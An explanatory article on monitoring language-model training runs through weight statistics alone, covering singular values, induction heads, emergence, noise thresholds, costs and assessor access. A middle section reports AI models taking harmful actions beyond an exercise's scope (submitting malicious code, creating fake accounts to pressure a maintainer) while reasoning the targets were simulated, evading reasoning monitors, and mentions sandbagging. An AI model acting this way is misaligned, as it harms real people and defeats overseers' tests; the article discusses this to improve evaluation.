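# Watching model weights for early signs of new capabilities in training, without evaluation data

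## What would it mean to watch a training run through its weights alone?

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights, and training sets them. During training, a language model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a batch of text, and then an algorithm called the optimizer shifts all the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Each such shift is a training step. At intervals, the developers save a copy of every weight, called a checkpoint. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with Pythia, a family of open language models whose training runs have 154 checkpoints each: one before training starts, one at every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

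Weight-only monitoring, also called "data-free" monitoring, computes a statistic from a checkpoint's saved weights and treats a change in that statistic as a possible sign that a new ability is forming. The usual way to learn what a checkpoint can do is to run it on test questions, but this method doesn't run the model on any input. The hope is that the statistic will change before the ability is visible in the model's behaviour. Interpreting a change is difficult because nothing in a file of a billion numbers marks which of them are involved in arithmetic and which in copying.

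### Matrices and their singular values

Nearly all of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another. The singular value decomposition is the standard way to describe what a matrix does. It writes any matrix W as a product UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are mutually perpendicular input directions, and the columns of U are mutually perpendicular output directions. Σ holds the singular values, which are the factors by which W stretches each input direction when mapping it to the matching output direction.

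Take the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). It turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 9), and it turns (1, −1) into (3, −1). The two inputs are perpendicular and so are the two outputs, which makes these the singular directions. The first input grows from length 1.41 to 9.49, a factor of 6.71, and the second from 1.41 to 3.16, a factor of 2.24. Those factors, exactly √45 and √5, are the singular values, and the matrix splits into one piece for each:

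```
[ 3  0 ]     [ 1.5  1.5 ]     [  1.5  -1.5 ]
[ 4  5 ]  =  [ 4.5  4.5 ]  +  [ -0.5   0.5 ]
```

The first piece accounts for 45/50, or 90%, of the matrix's squared size. Two common summary numbers measure this imbalance. The ratio of the two singular values, one form of spectral gap, is 3. The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared, is 50/45, or 1.11, so the matrix acts almost as if it had one dimension instead of two.

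A matrix in a real model has hundreds or thousands of singular values, and its spectrum is the list of them from largest to smallest. Random starting weights produce a continuous mass of values, called the bulk. If training then adds a strong component to the matrix along one direction, a value may rise well above the bulk and become an outlier. This is why monitoring the spectrum looks like a good way to detect new capabilities early.

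The spectrum also leaves out much of the information in a matrix. Swapping the two rows of the example changes the output for (1, 1) to (9, 3) but leaves the singular values the same. Flipping every sign also leaves them unchanged. The list records how strongly a matrix acts and along how many directions, but not which directions those are. An eigenvalue, by contrast, is the factor by which a matrix scales a direction that it maps back onto itself. The eigenvalues in the example are 3 and 5, but unlike singular values, eigenvalues can be negative.

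### Attention heads and the induction circuit

Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token has its own vector, which every layer adds to, and the running total is called the residual stream. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each position separately, while attention heads move information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that a head's work separates into two parts, each with its own matrix.

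A head has four weight matrices, named query, key, value and output (W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O). To find how much position i should draw on an earlier position j, the head computes a score from their two vectors, xᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)xⱼ, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The product W_QᵀW_K, called the QK matrix, therefore determines how much the head draws on each position. The head then multiplies each vector xⱼ by W_O W_V, weights the results by the shares and adds them to position i. W_O W_V, called the OV matrix, determines what the head copies. Both products are large square matrices, but a head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, so each has at most that many nonzero singular values.

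The best-studied mechanism made from such heads is induction, which is also the subject's running example. If a text contains the tokens A B and A later appears again, a model with induction predicts B. This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, attends to the token before the current one, so at B's position it adds information about A to B's vector. When A reappears, the later one, the induction head, uses its QK matrix to match the current token with that information, which gives B's position a high score. Its OV matrix then copies B into the prediction. The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared together in training. A model with a single attention layer cannot implement induction this way, because the induction head needs the previous-token head's output as input.

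Some of this can be read from the weights alone. A head that copies should raise the probability of whatever token it attends to. To test for this, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the matrices along the path from input token through the OV matrix to output token and examined the eigenvalues of the product. Random matrices have equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, while a copying head should have positive ones. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads, which agreed with inspection by hand. They also measured whether a later head reads what an earlier one writes, by multiplying the later head's QK matrix by the earlier head's OV matrix and comparing the product's size with that expected from random matrices. The eigenvalue test is good evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the probability of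 some tokens it is supposed to copy.

These were toy models without MLPs. When Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) moved to larger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, they found analysing the weights much more complicated and instead defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. The two-head account also fits larger models less well. Baherwani and colleagues brought out an ability in a Pythia checkpoint that did not yet have it by pasting in attention patterns from the next checkpoint, but a single head was not enough, and the effect grew as they pasted in more, up to 16. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that, in three models of about a billion parameters, most of the final induction heads appear within roughly the first 1% of training, but the circuit's membership still changes substantially as training continues. A monitor that tracked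 only the finished model's induction heads would therefore miss heads that were part of the circuit only earlier in training.

### What counts as emergence

The word "emergent" first became popular for comparing models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. For monitoring a training run, emergence has to be defined over time, as the point in training when a capability first passes a fixed behavioural threshold. Baherwani and colleagues use a simple version, the first checkpoint at which the model's most likely next token is correct. They used ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and runs of the same size differed only in the random seed. On a repetition task,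 the point of emergence varied between seeds. Some of the smaller models never reached it, while all ten runs did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. When a capability emerges in one run is thus a poor guide to when it will emerge in the next, which is a reason to want a signal from the run itself.

When a capability seems to appear at a threshold, the jump may come from how it is measured. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) gave this objection its standard form. Suppose a task needs five correct tokens in a row, and the probability p of getting each one right improves smoothly. Exact-match accuracy is then about p⁵, which is 3% at p = 0.5, 17% at 0.7 and 59% at 0.9. Accuracy stays nearly flat for a long stretch and then climbs steeply, even though p has no sudden change. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that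 annotators had marked on BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks or none. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same arithmetic outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps disappeared. A larger test set had a similar effect, because it showed that small models that had seemed to score zero were slightly above chance.

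Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that real jumps are impossible, and later work has found some that persist after a change of metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that some smooth replacement metrics, such as the probability of the right option on a multiple-choice question, measure the wrong thing because they do not capture whether the model separates that option from the wrong ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to tasks such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation that still look discontinuous under the new metrics. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), averaging easy and hard questions into one score can also create an apparent threshold when performance on each group is smoother. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a broad survey of research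 on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, since sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics, in the losses on single examples and in internal representations within one run. Induction is one of the better-supported cases, because the training loss, a continuous measure, shows a visible bump when it appears.

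When a capability seems to jump only because of the metric, a finer behavioural score already gives the warning, so there is no need to examine the weights. Weight-only signals would be useful for capabilities whose continuous scores also stay flat until late in training, or for which nobody has written a test.

### What each signal needs

Some signals, such as the eigenvalue test for copying, need only a single checkpoint. A more general family of signals fits a curve to each layer's spectrum. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) examines this family critically. Its best-known member is α, the exponent of a power law fitted to the squared singular values, with a supposedly healthy range from 2 to 6. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) uses a related procedure, comparing a layer's largest eigenvalue with that of a randomised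 copy of the layer and with the upper limit expected from pure noise.

A reading from one checkpoint is hard to interpret because many sets of weights can compute the same function. If you multiply the first layer of a two-layer network by 10 and divide the second by 10, then with the common ReLU activation the outputs don't change, but the largest singular value of the first layer becomes ten times bigger. Statistics that don't depend on scale, such as α and stable rank, are unaffected. But Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and found that they could often reset a middle layer to its starting values with little loss of accuracy, even though α went far outside the healthy range. They were disputing the claim that α measures the quality of a finished model. Although the value of such a statistic at any one checkpoint means little, it might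 still give early warning when tracked through a single run.

Following a training run through its weights takes several checkpoints. The simplest method is to plot the spectrum of each weight matrix over time. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) instead stacks a sliding window of successive weight updates into one matrix and decomposes it. The singular values then describe the path of training, and the largest ratio between neighbouring values separates the few directions in which the weights are moving consistently from the noise. Xu applied this to models with 51 million and 124 million parameters. The method uses only weights, but it depends on how often they were saved.

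Every other method needs inputs, including several whose names suggest otherwise. "Spectral" refers only to the mathematics, which can be applied to any table of numbers. A spectrum of activations, the values inside the network while it processes text, requires text. The indicator of Hennick and Corlouer (2026) requires a fixed set of examples. It records the losses on them over a window of training steps and takes the eigenvalues of the losses' covariance matrix. The local learning coefficient measures how flat the loss is around the current weights, so it requires data too. Attention scores on repeated random tokens need no curated test set, but somebody still has to run the model and decide in advance to look for repetition. Success with any of these methods is not evidence that one could have got the same warning from the weights alone.

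### What a warning has to do

An early warning has to come before the event. That sounds trivial, but a signal can track an event closely and still be useless. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds and asked what best predicted when each would acquire induction. The moment at which the previous-token head formed ranked the runs almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.977. A threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight, did exactly as well. The difference lay in the lead time: a median of 975 steps for the previous-token head, about 15% of the run, and 50 steps for the loss. The loss rule was detecting a change already in progress. (Both signals need inputs, so neither is weight-only.)

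A weight statistic can even change after the capability appears. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracked the gap between the top two singular values of a query matrix in small networks that grok, meaning they generalise suddenly long after fitting their training data. On two language-like tasks, the gap was small when the networks generalised and kept growing long afterwards. Anyone who looked only at the final checkpoint would have seen a large gap in the networks that grokked and a small one in the comparison runs without weight decay, and might have mistaken the large gap for a precursor.

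The alarm must also stay silent when no new capability is coming. Howe built an artificial language in which looking one token back is useful in itself, then trained on it ten models that could not acquire induction. The previous-token head formed in all ten, and an alarm based on that head alone gave a false alarm every time.

An early sign should also give some idea of which capability is coming. A previous-token head suggests induction, because researchers already know how the induction circuit works. A new outlier in the spectrum of layer 12 shows that some direction has become strong, but the cause could be a dangerous skill, a better grasp of punctuation or a change in the learning rate. Most of the existing evidence avoids this problem because the researchers already knew which capability had emerged. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all demonstrations of early warning from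 model internals are retrospective. The researchers studied the finished mechanism, chose a measure that suited it, and then applied that measure to earlier checkpoints.

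## What would a monitor that needs no data save?

A weight-only monitor would add to the checks that developers already make while a model trains. The training loss takes the least extra computation to check, because every training step already produces it. Developers also use losses to forecast test scores. Before training the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, Meta trained a series of much smaller ones and measured how the loss on a benchmark's correct answers fell as computation increased. It then converted that loss into accuracy. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the forecast for one set of questions, the ARC Challenge, extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of computation and only slightly underestimated the final score. Meta also tested the model partway through training. It lengthened the texts the model could handle from 8,000 to 128,000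 tokens in six stages, each of which lasted until the model had recovered its scores on short texts and could find a planted detail in texts of the new length.

Companies test for dangerous abilities under their safety frameworks. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and since GPT-4 the company has also let outside organisations evaluate early checkpoints before release. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates. Even with good access, it can be hard to decide whether a model has reached a framework's threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already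 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In the autumn of 2026, some external assessors began working inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gave as one reason that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught a recent security incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their task as assessing alignment throughout training, evaluation and internal deployment.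 Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Not having to guess the ability

All of these checks except the training loss require someone to choose what to test. After four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic reported that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. Those tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic has since added such a test and expects that other gaps remain. Meta's forecasts have the same limitation because they need a benchmark to forecast.

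A weight-only monitor covers every matrix, regardless of what the matrix does. That is an advantage, but an alarm seldom shows which ability is forming, so somebody would still have to choose tests and run the model on them. They would know from the alarm when to look, and perhaps in which layers.

Watching everything also produces many readings. A model shaped like Llama 3 405B has seven large weight matrices in each of its 126 layers, or 882 in total. Computing one statistic for each matrix at every thousandth step of a million-step run gives 882,000 readings. Even if only one reading in 10,000 is a false alarm, someone would have to investigate about 88 of them, with no obvious place to start.

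An alarm for new abilities also probably wouldn't have helped with Anthropic's incidents. The company was running those exercises to measure hacking skill, so the skill was no surprise. It had failed to anticipate the circumstances in which the models would use that skill.

### A monitor that the model cannot notice

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so the result may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Evidence that models think about being tested has become much stronger in 2026. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according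 to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less marked results.

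This makes both good and bad results hard to interpret. In Anthropic's replication of a similar incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because it was, Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. Newer models also behaved better in the AISI incident, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being evaluated.

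Reading the model's written reasoning doesn't fully solve this. Anthropic tested new monitors that do so after the fact and found that they would have missed its own Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A statistic computed from saved weights avoids this problem because it involves no prompt that the model could recognise and no written reasoning that could be misleading.

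It is less clear how much this helps an alarm for new capabilities. The 2026 incidents concern what models are willing to do, and a spectrum doesn't measure willingness. In the AISI case, the model's belief that it was in a simulation also accompanied the attacks, so the belief didn't hide the model's abilities. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A capability alarm would be most useful against sandbagging, where a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly on it, but these incidents are not examples of that.

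A model presumably has to be fairly capable before it can recognise a test and act on that. Induction heads form near the start of training, when a model can hardly do this, so there is no danger of it fooling a behavioural test for induction. The advantage of not running the model therefore grows late in training, but most research on weight-only signals has studied mechanisms that form early or small networks that could never recognise a test.

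### What an outside assessor could do with weights

Companies don't publish everything that bears on safety. Anthropic's October announcement lists details of compute and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. A monitor that needs only weights looks well suited to an assessor who lacks access to such information, because they could follow a run without seeing the training data.

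But the weights are at least as sensitive as the data, since anyone who copies them has the model. Developers have often given outside evaluators much less than the weights. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) had the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version through an API, which returns a model's outputs while the weights stay with the developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on broader access, including the companies' most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought. A weight-only monitor would need a different kind of access, to a series of checkpoints from the whole run in a form that allows calculations on the weight matrices.

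A developer could instead compute the singular values itself and pass on only those. A model shaped like Llama 3 405B has about 10.6 million of them. They take up 42 megabytes at four bytes each, whereas the weights take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nobody could rebuild the model from the singular values, because they leave out the directions in which each matrix acts.

The assessor would then have to trust that the developer had used the real checkpoint and had not altered it. The developer could easily alter it by multiplying an attention head's value matrix by any invertible matrix and its output matrix by the inverse. The two changes cancel in the OV matrix, so the model's behavior stays the same, but the spectra of the value and output matrices can look completely different. An assessor could guard against this by asking for the spectrum of the OV matrix, which doesn't change.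 Embedded assessors could in principle avoid relying on trust by running the calculation themselves on site. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) points out that there are not yet any standards for what such evaluators should be able to see, so whether they may do this is open to negotiation.

An assessor with only checkpoints would also struggle to explain what they found. During the Llama 3 405B run, Meta doubled the batch size twice, added more non-English and mathematical text, brought in newer web pages late in training, lengthened the texts in stages, and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end. Any of these changes could plausibly move the spectra without a notable new ability forming. To rule them out, the assessor needs the training log, which is the kind of information companies prefer to keep confidential. So the method doesn't need access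 to the training data, but it still needs the weights and a good deal of information about how the developer trained them.

A developer might also object to publishing spectra from a frontier run because they could help other developers move faster. Anthropic shared extensive internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, citing the same concern.

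### The cost in numbers

Arithmetic can settle most of the question of cost. In Llama 3 405B, each layer has a query and an output matrix of 16,384 by 16,384, a key and a value matrix of 16,384 by 1,024, and three MLP matrices of 16,384 by 53,248. Finding all the singular values of an m-by-n matrix, where n is the smaller side, takes a number of operations proportional to mn². The constant depends on the algorithm, and the calculation here assumes 10:

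```
query and output   2 × 10 × 16,384 × 16,384²   =  0.88  × 10^14
key and value      2 × 10 × 16,384 × 1,024²    =  0.003 × 10^14
MLP                3 × 10 × 53,248 × 16,384²   =  4.29  × 10^14
one layer                                         5.17  × 10^14
126 layers                                        6.5   × 10^16
```

The matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back would add about 1%. By the usual approximation, processing a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. One training step on 16 million tokens then takes 3.9 × 10^19 operations, and computing all the spectra of a checkpoint takes 0.17% as many. Computing them at every thousandth step of the run, which used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, would take fewer operations than two training steps.

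| Task, for a model shaped like Llama 3 405B | Operations | Same cost as processing |
|---|---|---|
| One training step on 16 million tokens | 3.9 × 10^19 | 48 million tokens |
| An agent writing 50 tokens a second for 10 hours | 1.5 × 10^18 | 1.8 million tokens |
| All spectra of one checkpoint | 6.5 × 10^16 | 80,000 tokens |
| 100 test sequences of 100 tokens | 8.1 × 10^15 | 10,000 tokens |
| Largest singular value of every matrix | 1.6 × 10^14 | 200 tokens |

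The saving is real when the alternative is a long agentic evaluation, in which the model works through a task by itself. Under the table's assumptions, a single ten-hour attempt costs more than 20 times as much as all the spectra, and evaluators usually need many attempts. Evaluations also take longer. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. At the speed Meta reports, about 400 trillion operations a second on each of some 16,000 GPUs, a training step takes six seconds, so training would advance by about 20,000 steps, or 2% of the run, in 34 hours. Singular value decomposition runs far less efficiently on GPUs than training does, but even at a hundredth of Meta's speed per GPU, one server with eight GPUs would finish all the spectra in 34 minutes.

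Computing the full set of spectra saves no compute compared with running a small synthetic test. Testing for induction on a hundred sequences of 100 repeating random tokens takes an eighth as much compute, and the result is much easier to interpret. A simpler weight statistic, the stable rank, could take even less. It needs only the sum of the squared weights and the largest singular value of each matrix, which you can estimate by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose. A hundred rounds of this on every matrix take as much compute as processing 200 tokens, and should be enough when the largest singular value is well above the next. Both the test and the stable rank take so little compute that the difference is no reason to prefer either.

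Storage is not a serious obstacle. Developers already save checkpoints so that they can restart training after a failure. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of one training run. Keeping a copy of the weights from every thousandth step would take about 0.8 petabytes, and Meta's storage system for that run held 240 petabytes.

Most of the expense of evaluation probably comes from designing tests and studying the results. A weight-only monitor would reduce this expense only if developers skipped their long evaluations when it raised no alarm. Skipping them would be safe only if the monitor almost never missed a dangerous ability.

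## Why might a new ability show in the weights before it shows in behaviour?

The best theoretical reason to expect an early signal comes from networks simple enough for researchers to solve their training exactly. In these networks, a skill can seem to appear suddenly even though the weights behind it have grown smoothly from the start. Whether a monitor could detect that growth depends largely on how much random noise the weight matrices contain.

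### Sudden learning from smooth growth

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network that multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then by another, with no other operation in between. The network is linear, so a single matrix could compute anything it can, but its training is nonlinear because the effect of changing one matrix depends on the current values of the other.

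The network learns patterns. A pattern is a direction in the inputs that goes together with a direction in the desired outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two are correlated in the training data. Suppose the first matrix carries the pattern with strength p and the second with strength q. The whole network then reproduces it with strength a = pq, and learning is complete when a reaches s. Training by gradient descent gives

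```
τ dp/dt = q (s - a)
τ dq/dt = p (s - a)
```

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Each layer grows in proportion to the other, so if both start near zero, both grow slowly at first. If p and q are equal, the equations combine into one with an exact solution:

```
τ da/dt = 2a (s - a)

a(t) = s·E / (E - 1 + s/a0),   with E = exp(2st/τ)
```

Here a0 is the initial value of a. The curve is S-shaped. With s = 1, τ = 1 and a0 = 0.001, the network has learned 1% of the pattern at t = 1.16, 10% at 2.35, 50% at 3.45 and 90% at 4.55. If a test required the network to reproduce at least half of the pattern, the network would fail it until t = 3.45.

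The matrices change sooner than the output because the output depends on their product. If a is the strength of a pattern in the product of two matrices, each matrix has a singular value of √a for that pattern. When a is at 1% of its final value, each singular value is therefore already at 10%. With three equal layers, each would be at about 22%.

The network also learns stronger patterns first. From the same starting value, it has half-learned a pattern of strength 2 by t = 1.90 and one of strength 0.5 by t = 6.21. Training on several patterns therefore produces plateaus and rapid improvements, even though every pattern follows the same smooth equation.

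The solution assumes that the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated and with equal variance), that the two layers start out balanced, and that the patterns don't interfere with each other. Saxe and colleagues compared it with simulations that started from small random weights and found it a reasonable approximation for both linear and nonlinear networks learning the same task. They expected its accuracy for nonlinear networks to depend on the task.

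However, the error on the pattern is proportional to (s − a)², which starts to fall as soon as a starts to rise. A finer score would therefore give the same warning, as it would for jumps that come only from the choice of metric.

### How noise hides a weak pattern

A real weight matrix starts as random numbers, and a growing pattern has to stand out from them. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) shows how strong the pattern must be. In a large n by n matrix whose entries are independent noise with variance σ²/n, the singular values form a bulk that ends at 2σ. Adding a pattern of strength θ, which maps one input direction to one output direction, leaves the largest singular value at 2σ if θ is less than σ. Once θ is greater than σ, one singular value leaves the bulk and appears at θ + σ²/θ. The point θ = σ is called the Baik–Ben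 Arous–Péché threshold, after the mathematicians whose work on a related kind of matrix made it known.

With σ = 1, a pattern of strength θ = 0.9 leaves the top singular value at 2. A strength of 1.1 raises it only to 2.01, a strength of 2 to 2.5, and a strength of 3 to 3.33. The squared overlap between the top singular direction and the true pattern is 1 − σ²/θ², which is zero at the threshold (θ = 1), 17% at strength 1.1 and 75% at strength 2. Below the threshold, the top direction doesn't reveal the pattern either.

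This makes the largest singular value very sensitive in one way. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a pattern right at the threshold accounts for only about a thousandth of the matrix's squared size, too little to notice in the total. But an outlier moves away from the bulk very slowly at first. When the pattern is 10% stronger than the threshold, the outlier is less than half a percent past the edge. The formulas hold for infinitely large matrices. In a finite one, the edge varies a little between random draws, so a monitor would have to wait for a clearer gap.

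### How much lead time the noise leaves

The two results can be joined in a worked example, which neither work contains. Each matrix carries the pattern with strength √a, so an outlier appears when √a exceeds σ. The time from that moment until the pattern is half learned is

```
lead = (τ / 2s) · ln(s/σ² - 1)
```

The starting value a0 cancels out, provided that it is below σ². For s = 1, τ = 1 and a0 = 0.001, the pattern is half learned at 3.45, and the lead times are:

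| Noise level σ | Edge of the bulk | Outlier appears at | Lead | Lead if the outlier must be 5% past the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.16 | 2.30 | 1.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.90 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| 0.71 | 1.41 | 3.45 | 0 | none |

At low noise, the outlier appears a third of the way through the time it takes to half-learn the pattern, when the error on the pattern has fallen by only 2%. At σ = 0.5, the error has already fallen by 44% when the outlier appears, and a modest safety margin removes nearly all the remaining lead. Above about σ = 0.71, there is no lead.

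If a pattern is weak enough that σ² exceeds s/2, the lead vanishes, and if σ² exceeds s, the pattern never leaves the bulk. With σ = 0.5, for example, a network could fully learn a pattern of strength 0.2 without producing an outlier. This kind of network also learns weak patterns last, so the abilities that arrive late in training would be the easiest to miss.

The example makes all the assumptions of both theories and some of its own. It treats the noise as constant and independent of the pattern, whereas training changes both together. It also assumes that the noise doesn't affect how the pattern grows. In a real two-layer network, random weights in one layer affect how fast the other learns, so changing σ would change the learning curve as well as the threshold. The example shows how lead time depends on noise, but its numbers can't be used to estimate how many steps of warning there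 would be for a language model.

### Turning before growing

The case for early warning would be stronger if the weights reorganised while the loss was still flat. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) reports such a case, called silent alignment. A network's tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on one example would change the output on another. Early in training the kernel is small, but it turns towards the directions that matter for the task. It grows only later, and the loss falls as it grows.

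In a two-layer linear network with whitened data, the turning takes time of order 1/s, while the loss starts to fall at about (1/s)·ln(s/σ²), where σ again measures the size of the random starting weights. For s = 1, reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.01 delays the fall in the loss from about t = 4.6 to about t = 9.2 and leaves the turning time at about 1. As in the worked example, the lead grows only logarithmically as the noise shrinks. Atanasov and colleagues also trained a nonlinear two-layer network on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The kernel had aligned with the task by about t = 50, and the loss began to move at about t = 300.

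Computing a tangent kernel normally requires inputs as well as weights. In a two-layer linear network, however, the part of the kernel that changes direction comes directly from the first weight matrix, so it can be tracked without inputs. As the pattern outgrows the random starting weights, that matrix approaches rank one, and its stable rank should fall towards 1 before the loss has changed much.

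Silent alignment depends on favourable conditions. In deeper networks, shrinking the starting weights delays the kernel's turning and the fall in the loss in the same way, so it doesn't automatically widen the gap between them. When the data are not whitened, the kernel has to keep turning while the loss falls, and the early phase is less distinct. Text is far from whitened, so a language model probably wouldn't show silent alignment as a distinct early phase.

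### When the bulk moves too

The noise in a weight matrix doesn't stay constant during training. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, analysed a network with a single matrix that learns to copy another matrix containing one pattern. Each step of size ε multiplies the remaining random weights by 1 − ε and moves the matrix the same fraction of the way towards its target. The bulk shrinks as the pattern grows, and an outlier appears after

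```
t = -ln(1 + r^(1/4)·σ) / ln(1 - ε)
```

steps, where r is the ratio of the matrix's sides and σ is its starting noise. For a square matrix with ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, that is about 40 steps, when the network has learned a third of the pattern. It has learned half by about step 69. The shrinking bulk helps, since the lead now disappears only at σ = 1. But a single matrix has no plateau, so the loss falls from the first step and is down by 56% when the outlier appears. Here the training loss is the earlier signal.

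Park and colleagues also found that large step sizes can make outliers a misleading sign. The bulk can expand and keep the pattern hidden. Outliers can also appear and then lose their alignment with the pattern as training continues, which would give a monitor a false alarm.

Outliers may also be temporary. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) describes a linear network in which some input directions vary more than others. An outlier may never appear, may appear and stay, or may appear and later return to the bulk, depending on that unevenness and on the strength of the pattern. Widely spaced checkpoints could miss a temporary outlier, and its disappearance would not mean that the network had forgotten the pattern.

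The threshold matters less for some other weight-only signals. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) reports signals in rolling windows of weight updates that were at least 20 times stronger than the threshold, so noise did not limit detection there.

### Transitions that give no warning

In all of these models, the pattern grows gradually and noise hides its early growth, but some abilities may arrive without any gradual growth. Hennick and Corlouer treat such arrivals as phase transitions in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*. Their monitor tracks how the losses on different examples vary together. Physicists distinguish gradual phase transitions from abrupt ones, and only the gradual kind reliably has warning signs.

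The weights can be pictured as a ball in a basin, with the randomness of the training batches pushing it around. If the basin has curvature k and the ball is displaced, its displacement from the bottom shrinks as exp(−kt), so it recovers in about 1/k. The variance of its position is also proportional to 1/k. Before a gradual transition, the basin flattens and k approaches zero. If k falls to a tenth, the ball takes ten times as long to recover and the variance is ten times as large. Both changes are measurable before the ball leaves the basin.

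In an abrupt transition, the ball crosses a barrier from one basin into a second, better one. The first basin can be just as curved right before the jump as it was long before. Recovery doesn't slow and fluctuations don't grow, so even a very precise monitor has nothing to detect.

In an intermediate case, a small part of the ability has to form before the rest can. A monitor could detect that part, but the full ability doesn't always follow. For induction, this part is the previous-token head, which formed even in Howe's runs where induction was impossible.

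The linear network of Saxe and colleagues starts near a saddle, a nearly flat point from which the loss falls in some directions, and begins moving away immediately, so it fits neither of the basin pictures. A signal therefore exists from the first step but is too small to see. Nobody has established which picture describes the abilities of large models, and different abilities may well fit different pictures. These terms are borrowed from physics, and the analogy could fail because training is not a physical system in equilibrium.

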